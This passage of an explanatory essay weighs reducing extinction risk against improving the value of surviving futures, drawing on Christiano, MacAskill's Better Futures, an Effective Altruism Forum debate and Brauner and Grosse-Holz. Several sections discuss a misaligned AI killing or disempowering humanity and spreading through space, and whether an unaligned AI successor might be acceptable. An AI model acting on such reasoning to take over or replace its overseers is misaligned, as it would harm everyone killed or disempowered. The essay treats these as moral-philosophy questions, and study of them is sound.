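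There is some evidence that people's values converge. Many societies have moved towards democracy and equal rights, and superintelligent advisers could clear up disagreements that rest on factual mistakes. But Forethought thinks the shift may owe much to accidents of history. It also notes that oppressed people won many of their rights by organising and protesting, which animals such as chickens cannot do. And people may not care what they would want after endless reflection. Someone buying a birthday present may suspect that they would give the money to strangers after a million years of thought, but they will probably still buy the present.

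Today's billionaires offer little support for the idea that great wealth makes people more generous as they run out of things to buy for themselves. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year.

Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people who still disagree. If most people want only a pleasant life in the Milky Way, they could leave the other galaxies to a minority who want as many happy beings as possible, and both would get nearly everything they want. A minority who cared about digital minds could also pay others to treat those minds well, if this were cheap. Baumann similarly argues that although most societies show little concern for animals, stunning before slaughter and basic welfare laws still prevent much of the suffering that would otherwise occur.

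The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, estimates that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. This is close to Christiano's factor of 10, but MacAskill averages over possible futures, including bad ones, while Christiano assumes that people bargain successfully.

The same bargaining that allows trade also allows threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. Even if only a small share of resources goes into carrying out such threats, the harm could outweigh the good on views that give suffering more weight. It could also do so on views that limit how much value happiness can add to the future but not how much carried-out threats can subtract. If happiness can add at most 100 units and each threat carried out subtracts one,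 then carrying out 101 threats would make even a universe of a billion happy galaxies bad on balance.

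## What follows for reducing extinction risk from AI

Christiano's practical advice in 2013 was to prevent disruptions, and he valued spreading altruism mainly because it might help with that. Human extinction would be the largest disruption, so his argument seems to favour working to prevent it first. But preventing extinction does harm if the future is bad in expectation. Even if the future is good, other work may help more, just as a charity that believes every life it saves is worth living might still do more good by treating blindness.

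### How much there is to gain

Christiano guessed that a bargained future would be about a tenth as good as his ideal. If the bargained future is worth 1 and the ideal is worth 10, survival is worth 1 and better values could add up to 9 more. Suppose a foundation can either cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point or close 1 percent of the gap between the two futures. Cutting the risk is worth 0.01, while closing the gap is worth 0.09 if humanity survives, so closing the gap has the higher expected value unless the chance of survival is below about 11 percent.

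The choice therefore depends on what people can change. Christiano thought that persuading another tenth of the world to share his values would improve the far future by less than 1 percent. If he is right, persuading those roughly 800 million people would do less good than lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, is more hopeful about improving the future. He separates the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century, which he calls Surviving, from the value of the future if it does, which he calls Flourishing. He measures Flourishing as a share of the best future we could feasibly reach, so that:

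expected value = chance of survival × value given survival

If the chance of survival is 80 percent and the survivors' future would be 10 percent as good as it could be, the expected value is 8 percent of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, while perfecting the survivors' future would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large. Improving the survivors' future from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as making survival certain.

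These ratios compare complete solutions, which nobody has. MacAskill thinks the best objection to his view is that improving the long-run future may be much harder than preventing a catastrophe, and he claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. He also borrows the economist Philip Trammell's point that a world that needs saving from extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average and saving it is worth less than it first appears.

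MacAskill mostly sets net-negative futures aside, though he accepts that s-risks might be the top priority under some values. He tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve 4 to 10 times the weight of good things. He still suspects that it is usually better to work on creating more good, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than suffering and thinks s-risks are hard to reduce.

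### The Existential Choices debate

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, voted on this choice during *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025. The question was whether extra work would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" or by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The organisers' wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a picture, without a number.

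In the comments in *Discussion Thread*, several people who favoured work to reduce extinction risk doubted that anyone can steer the far future. One of them was also uneasy about trying, because visions of the future that seemed harmless a century ago would probably look bad today. On the other side, one voter thought the far future was net-negative on average, and another feared that people would treat digital minds as they now treat livestock.

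In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), MacAskill argued that society will eventually spend a lot to avoid extinction. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percent chance of everyone in the country dying. By contrast, hardly anyone is trying to make sure that people put other star systems to good use. Tremlett doubted the calculation because officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller decisions.

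The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen made the more basic objection that extinction is permanent, while later generations can undo changes to values and institutions. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction, because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely and star systems may be easier to defend than to attack. Mogensen's gut feeling was that extinction is at least as likely. If lock-in is far off, the case for working now to improve the future is much weaker.

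The participants also disagreed about what counts as extinction. The organisers had defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so if an AI killed every human and lived on, that might count as survival. Tremlett wanted to count it as survival only if the AI's existence had moral value.

People's estimates depended heavily on how they defined extinction. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the *Better Futures* essays with MacAskill, put the chance of extinction this century well below 1 percent, partly because an AI would probably survive any catastrophe it caused. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, put it at about 90 percent without a moratorium, because he thought AI successors probably wouldn't matter morally. MacAskill gave a 1 to 5 percent chance of passing a point after which intelligent life would never return.

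### What would replace us

How much we lose by going extinct depends on what happens afterwards. The comparison that matters is:

value of preventing extinction = value of survival − value of what follows extinction

Space might not stay empty after human extinction, although people often assume it would, so the last term might not be zero. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that another species might evolve on Earth and settle space, or aliens might take the region we would have settled. A misaligned AI that killed us would probably spread through space itself.

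For an optimist, the prospect of someone else replacing us can raise or lower the value of our survival. Suppose human expansion would be worth 10, and someone else would certainly replace us if we went extinct. If the replacement would be worth 8, our survival adds only 2. If it would be worth −5, our survival adds 15.

The possibility of replacement always gives a pessimist some reason to prefer survival, provided that the replacement would also be bad. Suppose human expansion would be worth −1. Let p be the chance that others colonize space if we die out, and let x be how many times worse their expansion would be than ours. Extinction then has an expected value of −px, and preventing it is an improvement if:

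−1 > −px, which means x > 1/p

If p is 0.5, a pessimist should prefer survival only if the replacement would be more than twice as bad as we are. With x = 3, extinction has an expected value of −1.5, compared with −1 for survival, so survival is better. With x = 0.8, extinction has an expected value of −0.4, so survival is worse. This second result holds for any value of p, because even a replacement that was certain to come would be less bad than we are.

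The cause of extinction matters too. After a pandemic, a new technological species might need hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and by then it could reach fewer galaxies. We can allow for this by lowering p. If p is 0.1, the replacement has to be more than ten times as bad as humanity to give a pessimist a reason to prevent extinction. A misaligned AI would already be here, so p might be 0.9, and the AI would only have to be slightly more than 1.1 times as bad. Considering only the long-run future, a pessimist could therefore have a good reason to prevent an AI takeover but none to prevent a deadly pandemic.

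Survival might also let us relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. In a rough calculation, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a 20 percent chance that the universe already contains things we would care about on reflection, and that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on reducing what is bad. In expectation, about 5 percent of resources would therefore go to relieving existing suffering. They also assume that altruistic spending exceeds anti-altruistic spending by 40 to 1, so about 2.5 percent would go to creating new suffering. Survival would then relieve twice as much suffering as it causes, but this advantage disappears if the ratio falls to about 20 to 1. The calculation also leaves out suffering that people cause as a side effect, which may be the larger danger.

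### Would a misaligned AI be worse than we are?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe that, on almost every moral view, expansion guided by human values would be better than expansion by an AI with arbitrary ones. An AI might create huge numbers of digital minds to work for it, and if it were indifferent to our values, it wouldn't care how they felt. Pain evolved as a way to guide animals' behaviour, which suggests that it may be an efficient way to control workers. People would at least have some sympathy for workers who suffered.

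But an indifferent AI might also have less reason to create minds that can suffer. It wouldn't spread wildlife out of love for nature or fill a game with realistic victims for fun. No one could blackmail it by threatening to torture others, because it wouldn't care. Some suffering-focused writers tentatively conclude that misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans. Because p is close to 1 in this case, even a small disagreement about x can change whether a pessimist should want humanity to survive.

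In a 2018 essay, Christiano asks whether an AI that doesn't try to do what its operators want could still be a good successor to humanity. He imagines running simulations of Earth until one produces a civilization slightly less advanced than ours, and then giving its members control of the real world. They wouldn't be trying to do what we want, but they might be kind and thoughtful, and we might be glad to have them as successors. Christiano still concludes that an aligned AI is preferable, as a summary in *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* notes.

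He thought the question of which AIs would make good successors was neglected and urgent, and it was his best guess for the most important question in moral philosophy at the time. In the discussion that followed, he said that an AI's preferences matter much more than its experiences. If an AI wants to make some object that happens to be conscious, he doesn't expect much valuable experience to result, because nobody is aiming for it. He reasoned the same way in his 2013 post, where he argued that most value comes from deliberate efforts to create it.

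*Better Futures* treats a permanent AI takeover as worth roughly nothing. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects that such pessimism often rests on a stereotype of AI systems as paperclip maximizers with random, alien goals. If AI systems picked up some of our concern for others during training, a takeover could destroy much less value than the stereotype suggests, though it would still be a catastrophe for the people it killed or disempowered. Some concern for others also wouldn't guarantee a good result by Christiano's standards, since many people today care about animals and still pay for factory farming.

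### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Someone who can't tell whether settling space would be good might want humanity to survive so that wiser people can decide later. Those people could stay on Earth if they found that settling space would do more harm than good, but extinction would remove this choice.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the benefit of keeping the choice open option value, and they show why it is small with an example that uses invented numbers. We are equally unsure whether we would accept a suffering-focused view on reflection and whether good or indifferent agents will control the future. Settling space then has these values:

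| View we would reach | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. If good agents can choose not to settle, they won't settle when the suffering-focused view is right, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The −100 doesn't change, because indifferent agents will still settle.

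Even good agents would have to understand what settlement would be like, resist the economic pressure to expand, and prevent every other group from leaving. In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave the future a 90 percent chance of being worth between −0.9 and 0.9, and option value came to just 0.07. Option value would be higher for someone who trusts future people but is unsure which moral view is right, and close to zero for someone who mainly fears that those in power won't care.

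### What suffering-focused writers recommend

Lukas Gloor, who writes about suffering-focused ethics, thinks most work on extinction risk is unpromising for people who hold such views, but he makes an exception for AI alignment. Tomasik no longer supports efforts to reduce extinction risks other than AI. He had hoped these efforts would mostly prevent chaos and conflict, but he came to think that some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, have a significant chance of killing everyone.

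Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on preventing smaller catastrophes. They estimate that this adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction, partly because a damaged and divided world might race to build dangerous AI. Work on misaligned AI doesn't have this added benefit, because they think misaligned AI is more likely to kill everyone than to cause a disaster from which people recover.

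Many suffering-focused writers would rather reduce s-risks directly, which doesn't require deciding whether humanity's survival is good. They support research on preventing the worst outcomes from AI, better cooperation between groups with different values, and greater concern for animals and digital minds. Cooperation makes people and AI systems less likely to carry out cruel threats.

One participant in the forum debate suggested to a voter who thought the future was net-negative that this view might imply suffering-focused people should try to make extinction more likely. Another participant answered that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing. People can oppose a project without harming anyone by arguing openly against it.

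Suffering-focused writers add other reasons not to try to cause human extinction. Almost everyone else wants humanity to survive, and people with different values do better if they cooperate. Violence would discredit the cause of reducing suffering. The judgement that the future is bad may also be mistaken, and extinction would leave nobody to correct it. A failed attempt could leave a more brutal society that still settled space, and even a successful one might leave the universe to something worse. The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering, notes that only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals.

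Optimists and pessimists about the future both benefit from alignment when it prevents an AI from filling space with suffering minds, since it preserves the good future optimists expect and avoids replacing humanity with something that may be worse. But an AI that obeys a cruel dictator is aligned with him, and an AI that cares only about humans might mistreat digital minds. MacAskill therefore wants advanced AI to have good values that it can reflect on and to be willing to accept correction. He also recommends work to stop a few people from seizing power and to settle what rights digital beings should have.

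In the discussion Tremlett hosted, MacAskill mentioned another project that hardly anyone pursues: making a misaligned AI's future somewhat better even if it kills us. For example, the AI might not care whether we survive but still refuse to build workers that suffer. For a pessimist, success would lower x and so weaken the case for putting human survival first.
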